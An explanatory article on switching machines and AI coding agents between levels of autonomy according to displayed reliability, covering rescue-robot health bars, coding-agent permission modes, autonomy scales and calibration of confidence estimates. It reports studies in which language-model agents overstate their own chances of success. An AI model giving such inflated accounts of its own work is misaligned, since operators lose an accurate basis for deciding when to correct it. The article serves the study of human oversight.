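# Switching an AI system's level of autonomy according to its displayed reliability

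## The operator, the machine and the reliability display

Some machines can work either alone or under a person's direct control, and can switch between the two partway through a job. If such a machine also displays how reliably it is currently working, its supervisor can leave it alone while the display looks good and step in when it does not. Researchers have tried this with simulated rescue robots, and at least one company sells a software-writing AI agent with a similar display.

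### A search robot with a coloured bar

Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, simulated a robot that searches damaged buildings while its driver sits somewhere safe. In one setting the robot drives itself to waypoints marked on a map, and in the other the driver steers it with a joystick. The test arenas contained obstacles, uneven ground and noise in the laser scanner, all of which make such robots fail. The robot's map was also out of date, because the team had made it before adding the obstacles.

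The team added a bar to the driver's screen, like the health bar in a video game. Software combines the signs of trouble into one score between 0 and 1, which the team calls robot health. The score is an estimate of the robot's ability to do its tasks unimpaired. The bar is green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5. The colours blend into one another so that small changes around a threshold do not make the bar flicker.

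At the start of one cycle of the control loop, the robot is driving itself to a waypoint. The bar is green, so the driver is busy with something else, perhaps describing the last room to the rescue team. When the robot runs into rubble, its driving gets worse, the score falls and the bar moves towards red. The driver notices, decides that the robot will not get past the rubble on its own, and steers round it with the joystick. The score recovers and the driver returns control to the robot. Each switch changes what the robot does next, and therefore the next reading on the bar. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes the same loop in terms of trust: the machine's signals affect how far the operator trusts it, trust affects the operator's commands, and the commands affect what the machine does and signals next.

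Keeping a robot at one level of autonomy has often worked poorly. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes the problems people had when they drove rescue robots entirely by hand. At the World Trade Center in 2001, the drivers were short of sleep, saw little through the dust and made mistakes. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, plant workers with brief training drove robots for hours in hazmat suits. Those robots had some autonomous functions, but nobody trusted them enough to use them. Full autonomy has problems too. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) notes that autonomous systems are limited by their prior knowledge and their ability to adapt. These limits make it risky to rely on full autonomy in a place like a half-collapsed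 building.

Engineers were already combining human and machine control under the sea in the 1970s. They wanted machines to take over work that was killing commercial divers, but remote-controlled arms were clumsy and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for the job. They compromised on supervisory control, an idea from the 1960s. In this arrangement, a computer on the vehicle makes its own decisions for short stretches and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and sometimes reprograms it or takes the controls. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how such control changes with the degree of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces a progression from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale through the levels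 of driving automation to the levels that researchers now propose for AI agents.

### A coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on its user's computer. It can go wrong when it misunderstands a request or cannot make sense of a codebase. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists several settings for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. A bypass mode lets nearly everything run without asking. Auto mode is between the two, with a second model reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user. The user can change the setting at any time with a keyboard shortcut. Claude Code normally used to stop and ask, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on most of its paid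 subscriptions would start in auto mode.

The coding agent has a switch for its level of autonomy but mostly lacks a display of its reliability. Claude Code's status bar shows which mode is active, like a light showing that the robot is in waypoint mode. Users have to work out how well the agent is handling the current task from its output and from past experience.

Another coding agent, Devin, is more like the robot example. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), it rates its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan and when answering questions about the code. Below green, it asks clarifying questions. If it is unsure about its plan, it waits for approval; otherwise it carries on. Devin therefore changes how much it does unaided, whereas in the robot example only the driver could do that. Devin's rating is also its own judgement of its chances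 of success, while the robot's score comes from a formula that measures how badly its performance has degraded.

That difference matters to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An agent is more useful when nobody has to check each step, but Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that less oversight leaves more room for the agent to misread what its user wants. Adjusting autonomy to reliability is a way to keep using a fallible system while keeping it correctable. This is harder if the system itself produces the signal people use to decide when to correct it.

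### Levels, reliability and confidence

A *level of autonomy* is a setting that fixes which decisions and actions the machine takes without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue for keeping autonomy separate from capability, since developers can choose how much an agent does without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has more autonomy than a far more capable agent that must consult its user before every action. Because the two are separate, the level can be switched without changing the machine. The robot has the same software and sensors before and after the driver picks up the joystick.

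The *operator* is the person who supervises the machine and can change its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a user who directs all the work while the agent helps on demand. Here, the robot's driver is an operator even when they aren't driving, and so is a programmer with a coding agent running in another window.

*Reliability* is how often the machine succeeds at a given kind of task under given conditions. *Confidence* is an estimate, by the machine or about it, that it will succeed this time. If the robot gets through rubble in 60 of 100 attempts, its reliability in rubble is 60%, but confidence in the next attempt could reasonably be 90% if the gap ahead is wide and the scanner is working well. The operator is deciding about that particular gap, so a useful display has to show more than the long-run average.

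Neither coloured display gives a probability, so the colours help a user choose between tasks but do not establish whether any of them is safe to hand over. Ramesh and colleagues chose their robot health threshold of 0.7 from preliminary trials, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of reaching the waypoint. Cognition reports that work rated green is twice as likely as work rated red to end in a merged pull request, meaning that the project accepts the agent's changes into its code. That ratio would hold if green tasks succeeded 80% of the time and red ones 40%, or if the rates were 20% and 10%. A user might sensibly leave green tasks unsupervised in the first case, but should supervise every task in the second.

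### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about oversight describe the operator's position relative to the loop. An operator is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until they approve. An operator is *on the loop* when they don't have to approve anything but watch and can interrupt. An operator is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can step in.

A programmer using Manual mode is in the loop for most consequential actions. The robot's driver is on the loop while the robot follows waypoints. Picking up the joystick involves the driver more than approving actions would, because the driver then controls the robot directly. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight and reads the results in the morning is out of the loop for the night, even if a second model checks the commands.

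Users of coding agents tend to move from the first position towards the second as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users are still paying attention, but it doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

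An operator who is on the loop can end up out of it without changing a setting. Ramesh and colleagues note that this can happen to robot operators who have too little work, because they become complacent and trust the system too much. The driver may stop looking at the screen even though the interface still offers a joystick.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work often draws on, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help you achieve your goals when the situation is uncertain and you stand to lose something. *Reliance* is the operator's behaviour, meaning what they leave to the machine.

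Trust in a machine and reliance on it often go together, but circumstances also affect whether an operator takes over. A driver who trusts the robot's navigation may still use the joystick because there is no time to set a waypoint. Another may let the robot navigate despite distrusting it, because the rescue team is asking questions. An experiment that only asks people how much they trust a machine therefore cannot establish whether they would take over at the right moment. To establish that, the experimenters have to record who was in control and when.

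Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little. Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, means leaving the machine to do things it cannot do properly in the circumstances. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, although the crew could have intervened at any point. Under-reliance, or disuse, means rejecting a machine that would have done the job. Some paper-mill operators, for example, refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The manually driven robots at Fukushima may be another example, although it is hard to know how well their autonomous functions would have worked inside a wrecked reactor building.

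An operator can also have about the right amount of trust overall and still be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose a robot almost never fails in clear corridors and usually fails in rubble. A driver who regards it as "fairly good" everywhere will supervise it too closely in the corridors and leave it alone too long in the rubble. Raising or lowering the driver's overall trust would not help. The trust needs to follow the robot's capability from moment to moment, which Lee and See call temporal specificity, and the coloured bar is meant to make this possible.

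### Three conditions

For a reliability display to prevent a failure, all of these have to hold on the same occasion:

1. The estimate is right, so that it falls when the machine is about to fail.
2. The operator responds to it.
3. There is still time to act.

The chance of preventing a failure is then a product:

P(prevented) = P(warning) × P(response, given a warning) × P(in time, given a response)

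If each of these is 90%, the result is about 73%, so more than a quarter of failures still get through. The 90% figure is made up, but it isn't obviously pessimistic for any of them. Improving one factor also does little if another is close to zero. For example, a perfect reliability estimate doesn't help if the driver has left the room.

The estimate may stay green as the robot drives into trouble, or turn red when nothing is wrong. False alarms do not appear in the formula, but they take up the operator's time, and after enough of them the operator may stop responding to real alarms. A bad estimate can therefore undermine the second condition as well as the first.

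The operator's response depends heavily on the interface, particularly when the operator is far from the machine. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes this point about remotely operated weapons, where the interface is the operator's only sensory connection with the machine and also the means of overriding it or shutting it down. Israelsen stresses that a signal can change how much someone trusts a machine but cannot force them to act accordingly. There is some evidence that operators do act on such signals. In the robot simulation, eight operators steered a faulty robot by hand for more of the time when they could see the bar.

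How much time an operator has to step in depends on what the machine is doing. A robot stuck in rubble can often wait for its driver, but one rolling towards a stairwell needs attention immediately. With a coding agent, a bad edit to a file is usually easy to reverse, while a command that deletes a database can finish before the user has read it. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the agent actions in a sample of almost a million were irreversible. By that estimate, mistakes can usually be corrected afterwards, but roughly 8,000 actions in the sample could not be undone.

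Requiring approval for an action meets the third condition, because the agent waits as long as the person needs before acting. But it makes the second condition harder to meet. If the agent stops at every command, someone has to read every command, and a person who approves commands without reading them is only nominally overseeing the agent.

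## Levels of autonomy and the switch between them

An operator can approve every command, approve none, or use one of the other arrangements that engineers have been listing since the 1970s. These lists help explain what the operator changes by switching from one arrangement to another.

### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer on a scale of ten levels. Later work mostly uses the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). Suppose the search robot finds a corridor blocked and somebody has to choose another route. Each level would work roughly like this:

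| Level | What the computer does | At the blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The driver finds a route and steers |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen shows every open route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three shortest routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen highlights one route |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot waits for the driver to press "go" |
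| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | The robot sets off after ten seconds unless the driver cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot sets off and reports its new route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The robot sets off, and the driver can look up the route |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The robot sets off and reports only changes that its software rates as important |
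| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The robot sets off and accepts no commands |

If the driver is looking elsewhere, the robot stays still at level 5 but sets off at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the driver has no say before the robot acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the driver finds out afterwards.

The scale works well for a single decision, but a robot's job involves many decisions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each function can have its own level of autonomy.

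When the search robot is following waypoints, its scanner gathers information and its software computes the health score, chooses a path and drives the robot along it. The driver decides only where the waypoints go. An engineer could put this arrangement at level 1 by considering only the destination, which the driver chooses unaided, or at level 7 by considering only the path, which the robot chooses without the driver's approval and the driver sees afterwards.

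A driver who picks up the joystick takes over the choice of path and the steering, while the scanner and the health score keep running as before. Switching to the joystick therefore works well when the robot plans its path badly, but less well when the scanner is noisy and the driver is steering by its picture.

Ten levels for each of four functions would give 10,000 combinations, far too many for a driver to choose among while a robot is heading into rubble. Designers instead pick a few combinations and name them. Each named combination is called a *mode*, and most switches select a mode.

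### When the person is the fallback

Carmakers describe driving automation with six levels from SAE International, an engineering society. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) gives the current definitions. Level 0 has no driving automation. A Level 1 system handles steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must supervise either system continually. A Level 3 system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system also works only under defined conditions, but nobody has to take over to keep the risk down. A Level 5 system works in all the conditions in which people can drive.

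Automated driving systems depend on a person as the fallback at Level 3, but not at Levels 4 and 5. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, specifies that this person must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive both to the car's requests to intervene and to evident failures.

Coping with a failure is also a separate ability from normal driving. According to another entry in the glossary, *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a Level 3 system that can do all the normal driving may not be able to bring the car to a low-risk state in every situation that calls for it. A long record of smooth motorway driving is therefore weak evidence that the car could stop itself safely after a sensor failed.

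The search robot's coloured bar shifts the driver's role from something like Level 2, where they have to keep watching, towards something like Level 3, where they can wait for an alert.

SAE has also changed how it summarises the levels. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) called Levels 3, 4 and 5 "conditional", "high" and "full" driving automation. The 2026 summaries state when a person has to drive, which is more useful to someone behind the wheel, who cannot tell from the term "high driving automation" whether they can sleep.

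These levels describe the role designers expect a person to play, and people do not always play it. SAE points out that someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents according to the user's role. In their running example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, its tools and the request are the same at every level.

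At the lowest level, the user plans the research and does much of it. The agent can suggest search terms or summarise a report, but it does only what the user has requested or approved. At the second level, the user and the agent collaborate. The user can edit the agent's plan, keep some tasks and take over the agent's tasks at any time, for instance if the agent starts citing papers that do not exist.

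At the third level, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The user can comment on the plan, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may be unable to take over the work directly. At the fourth level, the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, so the user needs a way to specify in advance which actions require approval. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can read a log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot steer the agent.

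A user may therefore lose the ability to take over at Feng and colleagues' third level, whereas a car at SAE's Level 3 depends on a person who can take the wheel. A level number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. The names of the roles also vary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is a consultant at level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. The OECD's scale has only four levels, three of which correspond to a person being in, on and out of the loop.

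Feng and colleagues also propose a test of how much user involvement an agent needs. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they run it again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who gives feedback, and so on until it reaches that rate. An outside body could use the result to certify a maximum level of autonomy for the agent, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent gained a new tool.

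This would give the switch a sensible upper limit, but the user would still have to work out where to set the switch for the current task.

### The modes of a coding agent

Claude Code has a working version of such a switch. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in its working folders and takes a few other actions, such as starting a helper agent | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
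| `acceptEdits` | Also edits files and runs common file commands, such as moving and copying | Code that the user is reviewing |
| `plan` | Reads files and, where auto mode is available, runs commands that a second model approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| `auto` | Almost everything, with background safety checks | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| `dontAsk` | Reads files in its working folders and uses tools that the user approved beforehand | Locked-down scripts |
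| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

In a terminal, the user changes mode by pressing Shift+Tab. The desktop app has a mode selector, and the VS Code extension has a clickable mode indicator.

Some protections apply in every mode. The user can write a rule that blocks a particular tool even in `bypassPermissions`. The agent also asks before running a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder, although users can turn that prompt off in `bypassPermissions`.

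The modes cannot be neatly ranked from least to most autonomous. In `plan` mode, the agent gathers information, analyses it and works out what to do, but leaves the changes for later. This kind of arrangement can be described using Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions, but not with a single number.

A single scale would also obscure a difference between Manual and `dontAsk` modes. An agent in `dontAsk` mode needs less human involvement but can do less. In Manual mode, the agent asks before running a command the user has not approved, and waits for an answer. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code normally refuses the command. If the user is away, the agent in Manual mode cannot proceed until the user responds, while the agent in `dontAsk` mode can continue using its approved tools.

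### Control and reach

On most of these scales, a machine that does more leaves the person with less control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this trade-off is often unnecessary and that Sheridan and Verplank's scale made it look inevitable. Sheridan commented in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. An airbag is highly automated and gives the person almost no control, which is appropriate because nobody could react in time. Riding a bicycle involves a lot of human control and little automation, which most cyclists prefer.

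Claude Code's blocking rules support part of this argument. A user can forbid the agent to use certain tools and then let it work all night without asking questions. The user gives up control over individual actions but keeps control over which tools the agent can use. Separate axes do not remove every conflict, though. If the driver pushes the joystick left while the robot's software turns right, the robot can follow only one command. The ten-level scale describes a whole system poorly, but it is still a reasonable way to describe who decides in a case like that.

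Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate autonomy from *agency*, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect. Feng and colleagues had already distinguished the two, and Safin and Balta add five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
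4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make outside changes that are costly to reverse, such as submitting a final document or making a payment.

Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation day and night and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It has a lot of autonomy, but it cannot alter an official record. Another agent can update records and send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. They consider both designs practical. They are more doubtful about an agent that carries out a whole procurement process and writes to official records without sign-off, because nobody would check for mistakes before they took effect.

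They also point out that approving an action does not make it reversible. A payment is equally hard to recover whether a person approved it or the agent sent it without approval.

An operator who sees reliability falling can either get more involved, by approving each action or taking over, or limit what the agent can affect, for instance by letting it save drafts but not submit them. Limiting the agent can be the better choice when the operator has other work to do, because a mistake in a draft can wait until they return.

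### What happens at the switch

When the level of autonomy changes partway through a job, the job is already in some intermediate state, a problem that the scales do not cover. Engineers at MIT dealt with this in the 1970s while developing an experimental remote-controlled arm for undersea work. The arm's computer could carry out a stored series of movements, such as unscrewing a nut. The operator could interrupt by pulling on the hand controller, which gave them control immediately, or by pressing a stop button, which halted the arm until they decided what to do next.

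But by then the arm had moved, and the hand controller no longer matched its position. The engineers gave the software a separate takeover state to deal with the mismatch. Once the positions matched again, the operator could resume the stored movements or leave the arm on standby.

Software has a similar problem. If a coding agent has renamed a function in 12 of the 20 files that use it, the program is broken. Switching to Manual mode makes the agent ask before its next edit, but does not repair the program. A user who takes over has to work out how far the agent got, then finish the change or reverse it.

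The order of an agent's steps also matters when a person can interrupt it. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that handles returns for an online shop by confirming that an item has arrived, restocking it and refunding the customer. If the agent refunds the customer first and a person then interrupts it, the shop may have refunded an item that never came back. Feng and colleagues list the handover of control as an open design question, including how an agent should respond when its user asks to take over.

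The operator also has to know which mode is active. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator acts on a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in. This can easily happen in cars, because the SAE level depends on which feature is engaged, and a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features steers itself in either case. A driver who thinks the Level 3 feature is on when it is actually the Level 2 one may stop watching the road while the car still relies on them to do so.

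Names can add to the confusion. Shneiderman complains that Tesla's "Autopilot" sounds more capable than it is, which can make drivers less vigilant. In a milder example, Claude Code sessions now normally start in auto mode, but the value `default` in its settings selects Manual mode. Someone who types "default" expecting the usual starting mode will get more permission prompts than they expected, which is safer than getting fewer. Users of AI agents can also be unsure of their own role. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

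The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case of mode confusion in aviation. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down while the pilots were flying by hand, so flight that felt manual was partly automatic. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. Faulty readings from that sensor activated it before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Mode confusion usually means that an operator has misread or forgotten the active mode, but a pilot relying only on the 737 MAX manual could not have known that there was another mode.

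## How a machine's reliability is estimated

An operator choosing between modes needs to know how likely the machine is to succeed at the current task. Methods for estimating that likelihood range from counting past failures to measuring activity inside a language model. The usefulness of an estimate depends mainly on its calibration and discrimination.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a display shows a confidence c before each attempt, and let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The display is *calibrated* if, for every value p that it shows,

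P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

so that attempts rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_success > c_failure) + ½ P(c_success = c_failure)

An AUROC of 1 means that every success outranks every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

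An estimate can have one property without the other. Suppose the search robot tries 100 narrow gaps and gets through 60 of them, and three displays rate the same attempts:

| Display | Ratings | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% for every gap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Inflated | 95% for the 60 successes, 90% for the 40 failures | 0.39 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Informative | 90% for 50 gaps, of which 45 succeed; 30% for the other 50, of which 15 succeed | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

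The calibration error is the average distance between a rating and the success rate of the attempts that received it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the Brier score, so lower is better.

The constant display is perfectly calibrated, but it rates easy and hard gaps the same, so it doesn't help the driver decide which gaps to supervise. The inflated display would badly mislead a driver who took it at face value, because no attempt it rates at 90% succeeds. But it sorts the gaps perfectly, so an engineer with a record of past outcomes could relabel 95% as "yes" and 90% as "no". Relabelling the constant display wouldn't separate the easy gaps from the hard ones.

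Published calibration errors also depend on how researchers group the ratings. In real data, few attempts share the same rating, so researchers sort the attempts into bins by rating, often ten. If ratings of 90% and 95% fall in the same bin, the inflated display's error drops from 0.39 to 0.33, although no rating has changed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better.

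Even the informative display would not be enough to determine when the driver should take over, because that also depends on whether the driver would do better than the machine.

### Past success rates

For the simplest estimate, an engineer runs the machine many times on one kind of task, logs the results, and divides the number of successes by the number of attempts.

The observed failure rate can mislead when the machine has not failed yet. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be near 1%, since a machine that fails once in 100 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1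 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs.

A single success rate also gives every attempt the same rating, like the constant display. The engineer can improve discrimination by keeping separate records for corridors and rubble, but each record will contain fewer runs. If only 20 of the 300 clean runs were in rubble, the failure rate there could still be about 15%. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent and the robot stays the same. Three hundred trips down one corridor provide less evidence than 300 trips through different buildings, and a software update may make the old trips irrelevant.

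### Signs of trouble during the task

The search robot's coloured bar relies on what is happening now. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, borrowed the idea from hospitals, where staff combine a patient's pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score. Their robot has five vital signs:

- how fast it is getting closer to its goal
- how sharply it jolts up and down
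- how fast its position estimates are drifting apart, which happens when the wheels spin without moving the robot
- how long it has been stationary or going too fast
- how noisy its laser scanner is

The software converts each reading into a probability that the robot is in trouble, using a curve that the team set by hand after preliminary trials. For a robot that has been stationary for t seconds, the curve is

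P(trouble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(t − 2.5)))

A one-second stop gives a probability of about 10%, and a four-second stop about 90%. The software combines the five probabilities into one figure, p, for each moment. The health score is the sum of p log p over a period, and the later coloured bar rescales it to between 0 and 1.

The formula uses p log p, which is 0 when p is 0, reaches its lowest point when p is about 0.37, and returns to 0 when p is 1. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give a robot with every vital sign at its worst the same score as a robot with no problems. The scores made more sense in the team's experiments, possibly because the vital signs were rarely all bad at once.

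In simulation, the team added scanner noise and uneven ground and compared each run's average health with the time the robot took to finish. The rank correlation was −0.93, so less healthy runs almost always took longer. On a real robot, the correlation was −0.77, with the score based on only four vital signs because the robot had no sensor for jolts. These results show that the score tracks how badly a run is going. They are weaker evidence that it gives advance warning, because the score falls once the robot has already slowed down or got stuck.

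The score can also fall when nothing is wrong. It measures progress in a straight line to the goal, so a sensible detour can lower it. In one set of runs with the real robot, the health score dipped while the robot slowed to plan a route round obstacles, and then recovered. In the later trial of the coloured bar, three of Ramesh and colleagues' eight operators felt that the colours sometimes did not match the robot's state.

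A more serious weakness is that the score covers only problems that affect at least one vital sign. A robot driving towards an undetected stairwell is still making good progress at a steady speed with a clear scanner picture, so its bar would stay green until it reached the top step.

### Simulating the task beforehand

A robot that plans its own route can test the plan in a simulator before setting off. The best-developed part of the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework is based on such tests. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes the framework, drawing on earlier work. The framework's "factors" are different reasons to trust or doubt the robot, such as the quality of its planning software and the accuracy of its model of the world.

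In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used the method for a simulated robot crossing a grid of craters and debris. The robot lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. Before each task, it ran its plan 100 times in simulation. Software compared the spread of scores with a minimum acceptable score and converted the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

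The comparison uses two averages. The upper partial moment, U, is the average amount by which runs beat the minimum, counting runs that miss it as zero. The lower partial moment, L, is the average amount by which runs fall short, counting runs that beat the minimum as zero. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, combine them as

confidence = (U − L) / (U + L)

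which runs from −1 to +1. (The formula that Conlon and colleagues printed can never be negative when the minimum score is 0, which would rule out the two worst labels.)

In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, the minimum is 0 and a run is equally likely to score +25 or −5. U is then 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the confidence is 10/15, or about 0.67. Conlon and colleagues' scale would label that "good", although half of the runs fall short. The confidence depends on the size of the gains and losses, so it is not a probability of success. An operator who cares mostly about avoiding failure could find the label misleading. The same moderately positive value could also come from frequent small gains with a rare large loss, or from frequent small losses with a rare large gain. Israelsen and colleagues suggest variants of the formula that separate some of these cases, including one that compares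 the chances of success and failure.

Simulation can give an estimate before anything has gone wrong, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. If the search robot simulated its journey on its out-of-date map, which lacks the obstacles, every run would succeed, and running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The framework has a factor for the quality of the robot's model, which should fall in a case like this, but Israelsen and colleagues had worked out detailed methods for only two of the five factors, not including this one.

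### Asking an AI model for its confidence

Coding agents don't produce physical signals such as wheel slip, and their tasks are hard to simulate. The easiest way to estimate their reliability is to prompt the model for the probability that it will succeed.

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 programming tasks that required substantial changes, typically across several files (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). They used three of the strongest models of the time: GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One copy of a model did the task, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read files but could not run code or see test results. It gave its estimate before the work began, at three points during it, or after seeing the finished code.

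After seeing the finished code, GPT estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude 61% against 27%. The estimates also barely separated successes from failures, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better for all three models, despite using less information, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is.

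The models' confidence estimates during a task would not have helped an operator decide when to step in. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell by similar amounts in tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. The average was briefly about right as it passed the true success rate of 27%, but the estimates still separated successful tasks from failed ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

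In another test, the reviewing model was asked to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The standard reviewer gave one single-line fix, which later failed, an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would leave the new information out of its output, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Across the tasks, looking for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence dropped by about the same amount for good and bad code, so relabelling its original estimates would have worked better and cost less. For Gemini and Claude, confidence dropped further for bad code and discrimination improved, with Claude's AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.64, but the improvements in discrimination were not statistically significant. Looking for bugs is probably worth the extra cost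 for important changes, but all three models remained overconfident.

More recent models also overestimate their own reliability, to different degrees. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

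Stated confidence can be much more informative once the work is finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the other signals they tested exceeded 0.60.

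Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so their early confidence figures may describe searches they later drop. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried and dropped different searches, then rose to 85% when it found a promising candidate. On the benchmark this question came from, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction.

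It isn't clear why last-step confidence worked so much better for research questions than for code. One possible reason is that an agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen.

### Training a model to estimate better

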